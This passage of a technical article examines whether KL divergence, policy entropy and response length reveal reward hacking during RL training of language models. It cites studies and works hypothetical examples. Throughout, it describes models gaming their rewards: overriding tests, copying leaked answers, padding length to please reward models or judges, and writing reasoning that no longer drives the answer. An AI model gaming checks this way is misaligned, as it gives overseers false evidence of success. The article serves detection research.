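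This is the minimum increase in KL, which applies when the policy writes the rest of the output just as the reference would have after the same exploit. Real hacks may change more of the text and raise KL further. Gao and colleagues noted more generally that small, well-targeted changes to a policy can alter its behaviour substantially while adding little KL. They also noted that some changes raise KL without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward.

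The arithmetic also shows when KL should move. If the reference uses an exploit with probability q and the policy now uses it with probability h on every prompt, the smallest possible KL is

h log(h/q) + (1 − h) log[(1 − h)/(1 − q)]

| Hack rate now | Minimum KL if the reference rate was 1 in 1,000,000 | Minimum KL if the reference rate was 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 nats | 0 |
| 20% | 2.3 nats | 0.4 nats |
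| 50% | 6.2 nats | 1.6 nats |
| 100% | 13.8 nats | 4.6 nats |

The KL due to the exploit rises with the hack rate, so this part of the signal is coincident. It is also smallest for the exploits that a policy is most likely to learn. Training can reinforce an exploit only after the policy has sampled it, so exploits that the reference policy already produced occasionally can be reinforced sooner. If an exploit appeared in 1 in 100 of the reference policy's rollouts, the KL due to it can be as low as 1.6 nats at t50, when it appears in half of all rollouts.

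### A low reading after a hack

KL can even fall once a policy has settled into bad behaviour. In *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO*, Mukherjee trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, to summarise Reddit posts in 20 characters. The reward was minus the distance between the output's length and 20 characters, and a small penalty discouraged drift from the reference policy. The reward did not depend on whether the output was a summary.

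The policy began filling its 256-token limit with random numbers. Each output was 256 characters long and scored −236, far below the best possible reward of zero. The policy probably moved toward digits because English text that fills 256 tokens has many more characters and would score even lower. The run was therefore partly a hack, since digits improved the score of a full-length output, and partly a collapse, since the reward remained poor.

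Less than 1% of the way through the dataset, the reward and its standard deviation went flat, and KL was high by then. Since every rollout for a prompt now had the same length, all the advantages were zero. The KL penalty was the only part of the objective that training could still improve, so the optimiser reduced KL to around 0.05. KL stayed there for the rest of the run, although the outputs were still nonsense.

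If that figure is a per-token average, the total over 256 tokens is 12.8 nats. With that much divergence, the policy could start every output with an opening that the reference would write about once in 360,000 outputs. Once an output has begun with a run of digits, the reference is likely to continue with digits too, so the later tokens can add very little to the divergence.

KL could fall in the same way after a fully successful hack. If every rollout earns full reward, GRPO's advantages are again zero, and any KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference without necessarily removing the exploit. An engineer who looked only at the latest reading in Mukherjee's run would have found it reassuring, so a KL alarm should stay on until someone has read the outputs.

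### Spikes without a hack

A sudden rise in KL can have causes other than reward hacking. The rlwatch documentation warns that clipping in PPO, which GRPO is derived from, produces some spikes, and it suggests a threshold of 5 standard deviations for runs with bursty KL. A rare token can also raise a k3 estimate when the policy has hardly changed.

The KL penalty can destabilise training by itself. Shah and colleagues trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. A program set the reward by comparing each answer with the correct one. They varied the KL estimator (k1 or k3) and whether it was subtracted from the reward or added to the loss. Training was stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss. With k1 in the loss, accuracy became unstable at several penalty strengths, and with k3 in the reward, training collapsed.

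The problem lay in the gradients, which may not push the policy in the right direction even though both estimators give the right KL on average. The gradient of k1 in the loss averages zero, so it adds noise without pulling the policy back towards the reference. An engineer investigating an unstable run should therefore check how the software applies the penalty before looking for an exploit.

Training systems often use one program to generate rollouts and another to update the policy, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights. This mismatch is a further source of trouble for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. In *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured the mismatch as the standard deviation,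 over all tokens in a step, of the training probability divided by the generation probability.

In a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, the mismatch grew 88%, from 0.01418 to 0.02664. Over the same number of updates, it grew 2% in a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. The dense model was also smaller and trained on different data, so architecture may not explain the whole difference.

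Dong and colleagues trace the growth in the mismatch to errors in how much weight the training objective gives to individual tokens. To test this, they took a setup in which the mismatch had been stable and gave extra weight to tokens with a probability below 0.1. Even 20% more weight made the mismatch grow, while random changes in weight that averaged out did not. They call the mechanism objective-level hacking, but it differs from reward hacking because it doesn't depend on a flaw in the reward.

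Their objective had no KL term, and they measured the gap between the two programs rather than drift from a reference policy. The result still matters for reading KL because a growing mismatch means the rollouts no longer come from exactly the distribution the training program scores, which breaks the condition PyTorch gives for k3. Logging the mismatch alongside KL would help an engineer decide whether a spike comes from the policy's behaviour or from the software.

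### How early KL moves

KL divergence can give early warning that true performance is about to peak, but only if someone has already measured the KL at which it peaks for the same reward model and training method. KL normally rises during training, so without that measurement a rise isn't a warning sign. For a particular exploit, KL at best rises at the same time as the hack rate, and a narrow exploit may never raise it above the noise. KL can also fall while the bad behaviour continues, so a fall is unreliable evidence that the hacking has stopped.

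Gao and colleagues measured how true performance changes with KL, and Pan and colleagues measured how well distance separates finished policies. Neither result shows that a KL alarm generally fires a certain number of steps before a hack, so KL is better suited to deciding when to run other checks. Since Gao and colleagues' curve depends on √KL, an engineer could evaluate true performance each time √KL grows by a fixed amount, which would make the checks more frequent when the policy is changing quickly.

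## Reading policy entropy

KL divergence compares the policy with a reference model, whereas policy entropy depends only on the policy. One can change without the other. Suppose a policy chooses between two tokens and picks one 90% of the time. If training swaps the two probabilities, KL from the original policy at that position is 1.76 nats, but entropy hasn't changed.

Policy entropy usually falls during training, and engineers call a steep early fall "entropy collapse." Entropy also falls in runs that go well, so a fall may not be evidence of reward hacking.

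### From one token to a batch

At each position in an output, entropy is

H = −Σ π(token) × log π(token)

with the same sum and natural logarithm as in the formula for token KL.

| Next-token probabilities | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.386 |
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.90, 0.10 | 0.325 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.056 |
| 1.00 | 0 |

Training software varies in how it averages these values over a batch of rollouts. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) averages over the tokens of each output and then over outputs, which gives every output equal weight. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) does the same. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks.) *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*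 (2025) instead adds up the token entropies of a whole group of rollouts and divides once, so longer outputs count for more.

A batch's mean entropy depends on how it is averaged. For example, if one output has two tokens, with entropies of 0.693 and 0.325 nats, and another has eight tokens at 0.056 nats each, averaging within each output and then across outputs gives 0.28 nats, while pooling all the tokens gives 0.15. An engineer who copies an alarm threshold from someone else's run should check which average that run used. With pooling, a policy that merely adds predictable padding will appear to lose entropy.

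### Why training usually lowers entropy

Cui and colleagues derived an approximation for how one update changes entropy. For an update of size η, in the version for an algorithm called natural policy gradient,

change in entropy ≈ −η × Cov[log π(a), A(a)]

where a is an option the policy might choose, A(a) is its advantage, and the covariance is over options sampled from the policy. If likely options have the higher advantages, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. If unlikely options have the higher advantages, entropy rises. For ordinary policy gradient, π(a) × A(a) replaces A(a), and the intuition is the same.

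Cui and colleagues tested the ordinary version by training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and logging the covariance alongside the actual change in entropy. The two curves had very similar shapes. The covariance stayed positive throughout, so entropy kept falling. The covariance was also higher on easy prompts than on hard ones. On an easy prompt the policy's usual answer is already right, so training mostly makes that answer more likely.

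A hack often starts as an unlikely option, and entropy then changes differently. Suppose at one point in a coding task the policy either attempts the problem or overrides the tests. It initially overrides them 10% of the time, only overrides earn reward, and each update multiplies the odds of an override by 2.7.

| Update | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of overrides | 10% | 23% | 45% | 69% | 86% | 94% | 98% |
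| Entropy of the choice (nats) | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.11 |

The entropy of this choice rises until half the rollouts are hacks, which is where Deng and colleagues place the onset (t50). It drops below its starting value only when more than nine in ten rollouts are hacks, so an engineer who waits for that drop would detect the hacking well after t50.

In practice, the engineer wouldn't see the choice, because one choice between two options in a 400-token output adds at most 0.0017 nats to the average per-token entropy. A visible change has to come from the rest of the text. If hacked outputs are formulaic, with an average entropy of 0.10 nats against 0.30 for honest attempts, the batch average falls as the hack spreads, to 0.26 at a hack rate of 20% and 0.20 at 50%.

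### Lock-in or ordinary convergence

There are two accounts of why low entropy and reward hacking might go together. In the lock-in account, entropy collapses first. The policy stops exploring and keeps repeating whatever earns reward at that moment, even if it is an exploit. In the convergence account, any policy's entropy falls as it gets better at earning reward, whether it does the task as intended or exploits a flaw in the reward. Under both accounts, entropy is low in a run that a hack has taken over, so you can't tell which is correct from the entropy chart of one hacked run.

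The strongest evidence for the convergence account comes from honest runs. Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and coding problems. They used no KL penalty and no entropy bonus. Entropy dropped sharply at the start of every run and then drifted towards zero, while accuracy on validation problems rose quickly and levelled off. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. They fitted the relationship with

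R = −a × exp(H) + b

where R is validation accuracy, H is entropy, and a and b are constants for a given model and dataset. At zero entropy, accuracy reaches its ceiling of b − a. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with an average error of about one percentage point. Changing the reinforcement learning algorithm did not change the curve.

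This law has an awkward consequence for entropy alarms. If entropy starts at H₀, the share of the achievable improvement that a run has made by the time entropy reaches H is

[exp(H₀) − exp(H)] / [exp(H₀) − 1]

because a and b cancel. With the starting entropy of about 0.4 and the floor of 0.10 that Verma suggests, the share is 79%. An honest run that followed the law would therefore set off the alarm after making most of its progress, and every such run would set it off sooner or later.

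Cui and colleagues chose mathematics and coding partly to avoid reward hacking. Their law describes how entropy relates to true performance when the proxy reward is sound, but it does not establish how entropy behaves before a hack. They also say the law may not be universal, since other researchers have seen different entropy patterns with other starting models and with training data that the policy did not generate.

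Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, question whether entropy has any fixed effect on performance. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a coin-flip reward, which carried no information about whether an answer was right. Entropy fell steadily with GRPO's usual clip on updates and rose without it. Cui and colleagues' approximation predicts no change in either case, because a random reward has no correlation with how likely an output is. Chen and colleagues point out that the approximation leaves out clipping and the smaller terms of the update.

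The clip has this effect because it limits relative changes in probability. With a limit of 0.2, raising a token's probability from 0.50 beyond 0.60, or from 0.01 beyond 0.012, does not improve the objective further. The probabilities of likely tokens can rise more in absolute terms, so the policy becomes more peaked.

Accuracy did not consistently rise or fall with entropy in these experiments. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved as its entropy rose in training without the clip. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a stronger model, improved with the clip. On a harder set of problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved little over 20 passes through the data when trained with the clip. Chen and colleagues conclude that entropy and performance have no deterministic causal relationship.

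Coin-flip rewards give a policy nothing to exploit, so results from them are not direct evidence about reward hacking. They do show how entropy can raise false alarms, because changing the clip setting can lower or raise it even when the reward encourages the same behavior. An engineer comparing entropy across runs therefore has to keep that setting fixed.

The lock-in account has some indirect support. According to *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025), entropy collapses more on prompts that earned reward during training than on prompts the policy never trained on. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) links more severe collapse to worse calibration, meaning the policy's confidence is a poorer guide to whether it is right. Consistent reward seems to narrow a policy, and a narrowed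 policy can be confidently wrong. But both findings concern training in general, and neither shows that narrowing comes before reward hacking.

### A rule that waits for the reward to stall

Ignoring a fall in entropy while the run is still improving can reduce false alarms. *Long-MDR* (Tai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for research agents that search the web and inspect images over up to 75 rounds of tool use. Their rollouts averaged about 25 minutes per step after the first five steps, so letting a stalled run continue wasted a lot of time.

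Their rule uses moving averages over the last w updates. Write H̄ for average entropy and ā for the average score of the agent's final answers. The rule declares a collapse when both of these conditions hold for several checks in a row:

- H̄ has fallen by at least δ_H since w updates ago.
- ā has changed by no more than δ_a, in either direction, over the same period.

The software then rolls back to a checkpoint from before the collapse and resumes with a larger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate. When Tai and colleagues tried this in one run, entropy eventually recovered and validation accuracy rose above that of the original continuation. They changed both settings together, so it's unclear which of them helped.

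The rule is a sensible test for a stalled run, but it would miss most hacks. The score ā comes from an AI judge that compares each final answer with a reference answer. If the policy found a way to make the judge overrate its answers, the score would rise and the second condition would fail. Suppose δ_H is 0.1 and δ_a is 0.01, and over one window a hack lowers entropy from 0.4 to 0.2 and raises the judge's score from 0.45 to 0.60. Entropy has fallen twice as far as the rule requires, but the score has changed by 0.15, which is more than δ_a, so the rule raises no alarm.

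The alarm might not fire until the exploit has spread to nearly every rollout and the score can't rise any further. The rollback might then restore a checkpoint where the exploit was already common, and training would resume on the same flawed score. The rule also doesn't trigger on a sharp drop in the score, because any large change counts as movement.

Replacing the judge's score with a measure of true performance would fix this. For example, an alarm could fire when entropy falls but accuracy on a held-out check does not rise. But the held-out check would expose the hack even without the entropy reading.

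### Entropy explosion and artificial support

Entropy can also rise too high. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) calls this entropy explosion, where the policy becomes so random that noise overwhelms the gradients and learning becomes unstable. The paper notes that most earlier work addressed only collapse. Both can happen in a single run. Verma lists "entropy collapses, then explodes" as one symptom and recommends checking entropy, reward standard deviation and length first.

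High entropy doesn't guarantee varied behaviour. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* describes runs in which early outputs contained a range of reflective words such as "wait" and "perhaps". Between steps 80 and 200, the outputs converged on rigid templates built around words like "so" and "let", which the paper treats as part of the entropy explosion. A policy's wording can have high entropy while its outputs follow the same plan every time, so high entropy is weak evidence that the policy is still trying different approaches.

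Many teams now deliberately keep entropy from falling. The simplest method adds an entropy bonus to the training objective. Another, called clip-higher, raises the upper clip limit so that unlikely tokens can gain probability faster. Cui and colleagues propose two methods based on their covariance formula. Clip-Cov removes a small random share of the high-covariance tokens from the update, while KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to the tokens with the highest covariance. These methods can improve benchmark scores. *Recipe*, a page in the documentation of the open-source training library verl, lists average scores for a 32-billion-parameter model of 45.8 with plain GRPO, 50.3 with Clip-Cov and 52.2 with KL-Cov.

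Any of these methods can disable an entropy alarm. The policy can satisfy an entropy bonus by varying its comments and variable names while it overrides the tests in every rollout. If the choice to override is a single token with zero entropy and the other 399 tokens average 0.30, the whole output still averages 0.299. Neither a threshold on the average nor one on its rate of change would detect this.

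Entropy stops being informative once adaptive control responds to it. The strength of the intervention, such as the size of the bonus needed to keep entropy on target, is then a better measure. With Clip-Cov or KL-Cov, the measure to use is the covariance itself. These measures would show how hard training is pushing towards a narrower policy, although learning without reward hacking also pushes in that direction.

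### Finding an exploit and keeping it

Under the lock-in account, a policy with low entropy keeps an exploit it already has. The account does not cover the discovery of exploits, which low entropy may make less likely.

In Cui and colleagues' setup, each training step samples 4,096 rollouts. An exploit with a probability of one in a million per rollout would turn up in about 0.4% of steps, an average wait of about 240 steps. If the policy narrows and that probability falls tenfold, the wait grows to about 2,400 steps, longer than most runs. Narrowing could also shorten the wait if the exploit resembles what the policy already tends to write. The batch-average entropy doesn't show which is happening.

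*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found that rare solutions tend to appear alongside elevated entropy during training. The paper is about reasoning, and exploits may not behave the same way. If they do, an alarm triggered only by falling entropy would probably miss the moment when the policy discovers an exploit.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) provides the best evidence on persistence. Wang, an independent researcher, trained agents in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The agents received a reward for completing a task and a small additional reward for accurately predicting their next observation. When every rollout in a group failed the task, their rewards differed mainly in the prediction component, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnified those small differences into full-sized advantages. The agents learned to stay where nothing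 surprising happened. Prediction accuracy reached 100% and task success fell to zero.

Once this happened, none of the attempted remedies worked. One run continued for another 120 steps without recovering. In another, Wang gradually reduced the prediction reward to zero, but the run did not recover. In a third, Wang removed the division by the standard deviation 70 steps after success had reached zero, and all 11 later checkpoints still scored zero.

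In these runs, however, entropy rose again after the collapse, to between 0.39 and 0.52 depending on the model. The agents' wording was fairly varied, but their behaviour was still stuck, so the rise in entropy wasn't a sign of recovery.

In other runs from the study, the level of entropy did not distinguish failure from improvement. Wang also trained the agents to predict observations through a separate loss, with no prediction reward. In one 8-billion-parameter run, entropy fell from 0.45 to 0.03 and success stayed at zero for 130 steps. In a 4-billion-parameter run with the same loss, entropy fell to 0.04, and then success jumped from 28% to 59% between steps 65 and 72. An alarm at Verma's floor of 0.10 would have fired in both runs, and stopping the 4-billion-parameter run in response would have ended it just before its largest improvement.

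### A comparison at equal reward

Proxy reward and policy entropy tend to move together, so entropy can appear to predict a hack when it only reflects how far training has progressed. Comparing hacked and honest runs at the same proxy reward would remove that effect.

A good test of the lock-in account would train many copies of one policy on a reward with a known loophole, varying the random seed but keeping the clip setting and any entropy bonus the same. For each run that hacked, the analyst would measure entropy before the onset, because a hack can change both reward and entropy once it spreads. The analyst would then compare that reading with readings from unhacked runs at the same reward level. Lower entropy in the runs that later hacked would support the lock-in account. If the readings were the same, entropy would add nothing to what the reward curve already shows.

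No published test of this kind appears to exist. Cui and colleagues studied tasks chosen to avoid hacking, Chen and colleagues used a reward with nothing to exploit, and Tai and colleagues looked for stalled runs.

Wang built an alarm that fires when entropy has declined while prediction accuracy is at least 95% and episodes last at least 95% of the maximum length. Wang set the thresholds on four collapsed runs, then tested the alarm on three others that collapsed because of the prediction reward. It fired 73, 53 and 13 steps before the collapse. It also flagged at most one of eleven runs that looked healthy during training, and that run scored below its baseline in a later evaluation.

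The result is promising, but the sample is small. With three detections out of three, the 95% interval for the true detection rate extends down to 29%. With one false alarm in eleven, the interval for the false alarm rate extends up to 41%. The lead times also depend on how collapse is defined. In the original 4-billion-parameter run, success began falling near step 45 and reached zero at step 85. In a similar run, an alarm 13 steps before zero would come after most of the decline.

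The result also provides little evidence about entropy by itself. Wang did not match the healthy runs to the collapsed ones on reward, and the rule relies heavily on knowing what the exploit would be. A prediction accuracy near 100% means the policy has almost maximized the part of the reward it is exploiting. An engineer who doesn't know the loophole has no equivalent metric to combine with entropy.

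### Timing

Entropy will often fall before a hack, because it falls early in almost every run without entropy control. In the CHERRL runs, the latest that hacking began was step 478. An entropy alarm at step 100 in that run would have a lead time of 378 steps, even if the fall had nothing to do with the hack. Until someone runs the comparison at equal reward, an early fall in entropy should count as a sign of convergence, not as a leading signal of hacking.

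The part of the entropy change that an exploit causes comes later. The entropy of the choice to hack rises until about t50 and then falls, and any fall caused by formulaic outputs happens only as fast as the hack rate rises. At best, entropy therefore signals a hack as it happens. A sharp fall is still a good reason to read some rollouts, particularly if the reward is climbing at the same time, because Long-MDR's rule ignores that case.

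## Reading response length

Response length is the easiest training metric to log, since it is just a token count per rollout. In *The post-training instrument cluster*, a guide to monitoring training runs, von Csefalvay (2025) calls length one of the earliest indicators of reward hacking and claims that changes in it often precede more obvious failures by hundreds of steps. The guide gives no data for this. It recommends investigating any run whose mean length moves more than 30% from its level before training.

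Response length can grow because a reward model or AI judge gives longer answers higher scores, because the loss function favours long outputs regardless of the reward, or because the policy is solving harder problems that take more working. Only the first is reward hacking, but all three can produce the same rising curve.

### Rewards that favour long answers

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* ranks exploiting writing style, especially length, as the most common form of reward hacking. The classic measurement comes from *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models against reward models. Mean response length rose on all three tasks.

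To see how much of the reward gain depended on length, they sorted outputs into 20-token bands. They compared the average reward before and after training within each band, then averaged the differences, giving more weight to bands with more outputs. This weighted average is the reward gain at equal length, and the rest of the gain comes from longer answers.

| Task | Mean tokens before and after | Share of reward gain at equal length | Share explained by length |
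|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (long answers to questions) | 100, 230 | 2.0% | 98.0% |
| Stack (technical questions) | 203, 257 | 53.4% | 46.6% |
| RLCD (dialogue) | 59, 94 | 27.2% | 72.8% |

On WebGPT and Stack, few outputs from before training were as long as those from after it, so the comparison relies on the few length bands that contain both. A stronger KL penalty kept the lengths before and after training closer. The share of the reward gain that remained at equal length was then 15.1% on WebGPT and 56.5% on Stack. The WebGPT figure is therefore imprecise, but length still explains most of the gain there.

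Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a score based only on how close an output was to a target length. On WebGPT, AI annotators preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the real reward model. Any preference the annotators have for length can't fully explain this result, because taking the longest of eight samples from the starting model gave even longer answers, and those won only 48% of comparisons. Training for length apparently changed the answers in other ways that the annotators liked, so growth in length doesn't prove that quality has fallen.

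The bias came mainly from the reward models. In the WebGPT preference data, the longer answer was preferred only 55.7% of the time, yet among eight outputs for the same prompt, the correlation between length and the trained reward model's score averaged 0.72. Engineers can compute this correlation before RL training starts by sampling answers from the starting policy. On Stack, balancing the preference data by length shortened the policy's answers to 148 tokens, and annotators preferred them to answers from ordinary PPO 57% of the time.

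More recent reward models don't all favour length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on school mathematics, with correct answers that were either concise or verbose. A DeBERTa reward model chose the correct answer 83.7% of the time when it was verbose and 49.5% when it was concise. The other four did better with concise answers. One of these, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, scored 81.2% on concise answers and 56.2% on verbose ones. Training against a model like that could make outputs shorter.

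The evidence on AI judges is also mixed. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) summarises earlier findings that GPT-4 favoured longer answers of comparable quality. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of its five judges still favoured longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured concise ones. When the longer answer was more complete, all five usually chose it, with accuracies from 88% to 100%. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured a length bias below 0.011 in all 21 of its judges, but it used a single scoring rubric and warns against generalising from it.

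A small bias in a judge can still matter in training. Suppose four rollouts are equally good, but the judge gives the two longer ones 0.81 and the two shorter ones 0.80. GRPO's division by the standard deviation turns that gap into advantages of 1 and −1, just as it magnified the small prediction rewards in Wang's household-task runs. In *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) trained summarisation models on the preferences of fixed AI judges and found gaming patterns that included a 40% increase in length with no added information. Their method learns from pairs of answers, so the result shows the risk but not how quickly it would appear under GRPO.

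### A loss that favours long wrong answers

Length can grow even when the reward checks only whether the final answer is correct. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, traced one cause to the way GRPO averages its loss. Leaving out the clip, the update follows the gradient of

(1/G) × Σ over rollouts [(A / L) × Σ over tokens log π(token)]

where G is the number of rollouts in the group, A is a rollout's advantage and L is its length in tokens. Each token therefore has a weight of A / (G × L). The ordinary policy gradient has no division by L. The log probability of an output is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so every token should have a weight proportional to A, however long the output is.

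Take a group with two correct and two wrong answers, one of each at 100 tokens and one of each at 400.

| Answer | Advantage | Weight per token, averaging within each answer | Weight per token, averaging over all 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 tokens | 1 | 0.0025 | 0.001 |
| Correct, 400 tokens | 1 | 0.000625 | 0.001 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −1 | −0.0025 | −0.001 |
| Wrong, 400 tokens | −1 | −0.000625 | −0.001 |

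GRPO averages the loss over the tokens in each response. If two wrong answers have the same advantage and one is four times as long as the other, the update pushes down the probability of each token in the shorter one four times as hard. For two such correct answers, it pushes up the probability of each token in the shorter one four times as hard. The policy therefore learns to write shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones.

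These two pressures can cancel at the start of an answer, when the policy could still turn out to be right or wrong, but not after a mistake that makes success unlikely. From that point almost every continuation has a negative advantage, and the longer ones get a smaller penalty per token, so the bias shows up mainly in wrong answers. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) adds that hard training problems increase the pressure toward longer answers, because more rollouts fail, until the policy can solve most of those problems.

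Two other papers give similar accounts. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) explains that GRPO favours shorter outputs when it trains only on correct answers and longer ones when it trains only on wrong answers. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a simpler fine-tuning method also produced longer outputs when its training data included both correct and wrong answers.

Liu and colleagues repair the loss in a method they call Dr. GRPO, which replaces L with a constant, such as the maximum output length, and removes the division by the standard deviation. In a comparison on competition mathematics with Qwen2.5-1.5B, length rose with reward under both methods. Under GRPO it kept rising after the reward gains had slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited its growth. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers on the test benchmarks much shorter without reducing accuracy. Switching to PPO may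 not avoid the problem, because Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in five open-source implementations of it.

Verma's handbook gives the opposite account. It attributes the bias to averaging over all tokens in the batch, because long outputs then contribute more to the total, and recommends averaging within each output first. Liu and colleagues identify that recommended formula as the source of the bias, so an engineer who followed Verma's advice when length rose would be adding the bias.

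The algebra supports Liu and colleagues. Long outputs contribute more under token averaging, as they should, because they contain more token choices. Verma also describes a long wrong answer whose penalty is spread thinly over many tokens, which happens when the loss is averaged within each answer. Token averaging has a smaller flaw. Its divisor changes from batch to batch, so a batch of long outputs gets a smaller update per token. A constant divisor avoids this too.

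### Reasoning that takes more tokens

The best-known example of healthy growth in response length is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without first fine-tuning it on worked examples. Liu and colleagues describe its outputs growing longer throughout training while its reasoning improved. Many researchers took the growth as a sign that the model was learning to check and correct itself.

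Liu and colleagues question that reading. DeepSeek-V3-Base, R1-Zero's starting model, already wrote words such as "wait" and went back over its work before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero did this more often, but its self-reflective answers weren't necessarily more accurate. Some of the growth in response length could also have come from GRPO's length bias.

However, length still rose with reward in their Dr. GRPO run, where that bias was absent. This fits the idea that harder problems need more working, but a correlation between two rising curves can't establish it. A more direct test is to shorten the reasoning and measure accuracy. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of code generation research, describes one such study, in which modest cuts to the number of reasoning steps often left success on standard coding tasks unchanged. Some of the extra reasoning is evidently unnecessary,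 even in models that benefit from reasoning overall.

### Two runs that double in length

An engineer can distinguish these causes by taking four measurements on a fixed set of held-out problems. Suppose two hypothetical runs start from the same policy and use the same reward model, which favours long answers, and mean response length doubles in both.

| | Start | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
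| Mean length (tokens) | 400 | 800 | 800 |
| Mean reward | 2.0 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Accuracy | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Tokens per correct answer | 1,000 | 1,333 | 2,000 |
| Mean length of correct answers | 350 | 700 | 700 |
| Mean length of wrong answers | 433 | 950 | 867 |
| Accuracy with a 400-token budget | 35% | 38% | 35% |
| Mean reward, answers under 600 tokens | 1.9 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Mean reward, answers of 600 tokens or more | 2.9 | 3.4 | 2.9 |

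Reward rose in both runs, but run A learned to solve more problems and run B learned to pad.

**Tokens per correct answer** is the total number of tokens written, including those in wrong answers, divided by the number of correct answers. It doubles in run B, but it also rises by a third in run A. When length doubles, the figure stays level only if accuracy also doubles, which is impossible for a policy that already solves more than half the problems. The number of extra tokens per additional correct answer is more informative. Over 100 problems, both runs write 40,000 more tokens than the starting policy. Run A solves 20 more problems, at 2,000 extra tokens each, while run B solves no additional problems.

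**Splitting length by correctness** helps identify a faulty loss. In run B, correct and wrong answers both double in length, as they would when the reward favors length in all answers. If correct answers had stayed at 350 tokens and wrong ones had grown to 1,100, the mean would also be 800, but the likely cause would be GRPO's averaging. The comparison should use the same problems each time, because answers to hard problems tend to be both longer and wrong.

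**Accuracy under a fixed token budget** tests whether the extra tokens improve accuracy. The engineer cuts each output at 400 tokens, makes the policy answer immediately, and compares the result with accuracy at full length. Run A's accuracy drops from 60% to 38%, so nearly all of its improvement depends on the later tokens. Run B's drops from 40% to 35%, exactly as the starting policy's does. A large drop doesn't show that the policy needs that many tokens, since training with a smaller budget might have taught it to solve the same problems with fewer.

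**Reward at equal length** compares rewards within two wide length bands, following the method of Singhal and colleagues. In both runs, most outputs moved from the short band to the long one, which raised the mean reward by 0.8. In run A, reward also rose by 0.5 within each band, which was 38% of the total gain. In run B, it did not rise within either band. The test doesn't need reference answers, so it suits tasks such as open-ended advice. But a policy that learned to praise its own answers would also gain reward within each band, so passing the test rules out only the length exploit. The test can also be too strict, because some of the gain that comes with length may reflect useful detail.

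The maximum output length can distort all of these figures. When many rollouts reach the limit, the mean length stops rising even if the policy would write more. Von Csefalvay suggests comparing the mean length of all outputs with the mean for those that ended on their own, and investigating if more than 20% of outputs reach the limit.

### Exploits that need less reasoning

Many exploits don't involve long answers. Overriding a test function takes less work than fixing a program, and copying a leaked answer takes less work than solving the problem. Outputs still may not get shorter when the policy finds such a shortcut, because it can keep writing plausible reasoning that no longer determines its answer.

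Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, developed a test for this called TRACE. They cut the policy's written reasoning at several points, make the policy answer at each one, and record the average proxy reward. On mathematics problems, they sample five answers per cut. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of the reasoning kept. A high score means the policy could earn the reward early in its reasoning.

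| Share of reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | TRACE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Copied answer | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Honest solution with long checking | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.68 |

The numbers in this table are invented, but the first two rows follow the pattern the researchers found. They trained some policies in settings with planted loopholes and compared them with policies trained without any. In one mathematics setting, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem ID. In another, the checker accepted any negative number. One coding setting gave full reward to any program that contained the keyword "else".

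In the problem-ID setting, the TRACE score rose sharply once the policy began to hack and stayed flat in the clean run. Reasoning length and the KL measure changed in similar ways in both runs, so neither could be used to detect the hack. The clean policy needed almost all of its reasoning to earn the reward, which is direct evidence that long reasoning can help solve the task.

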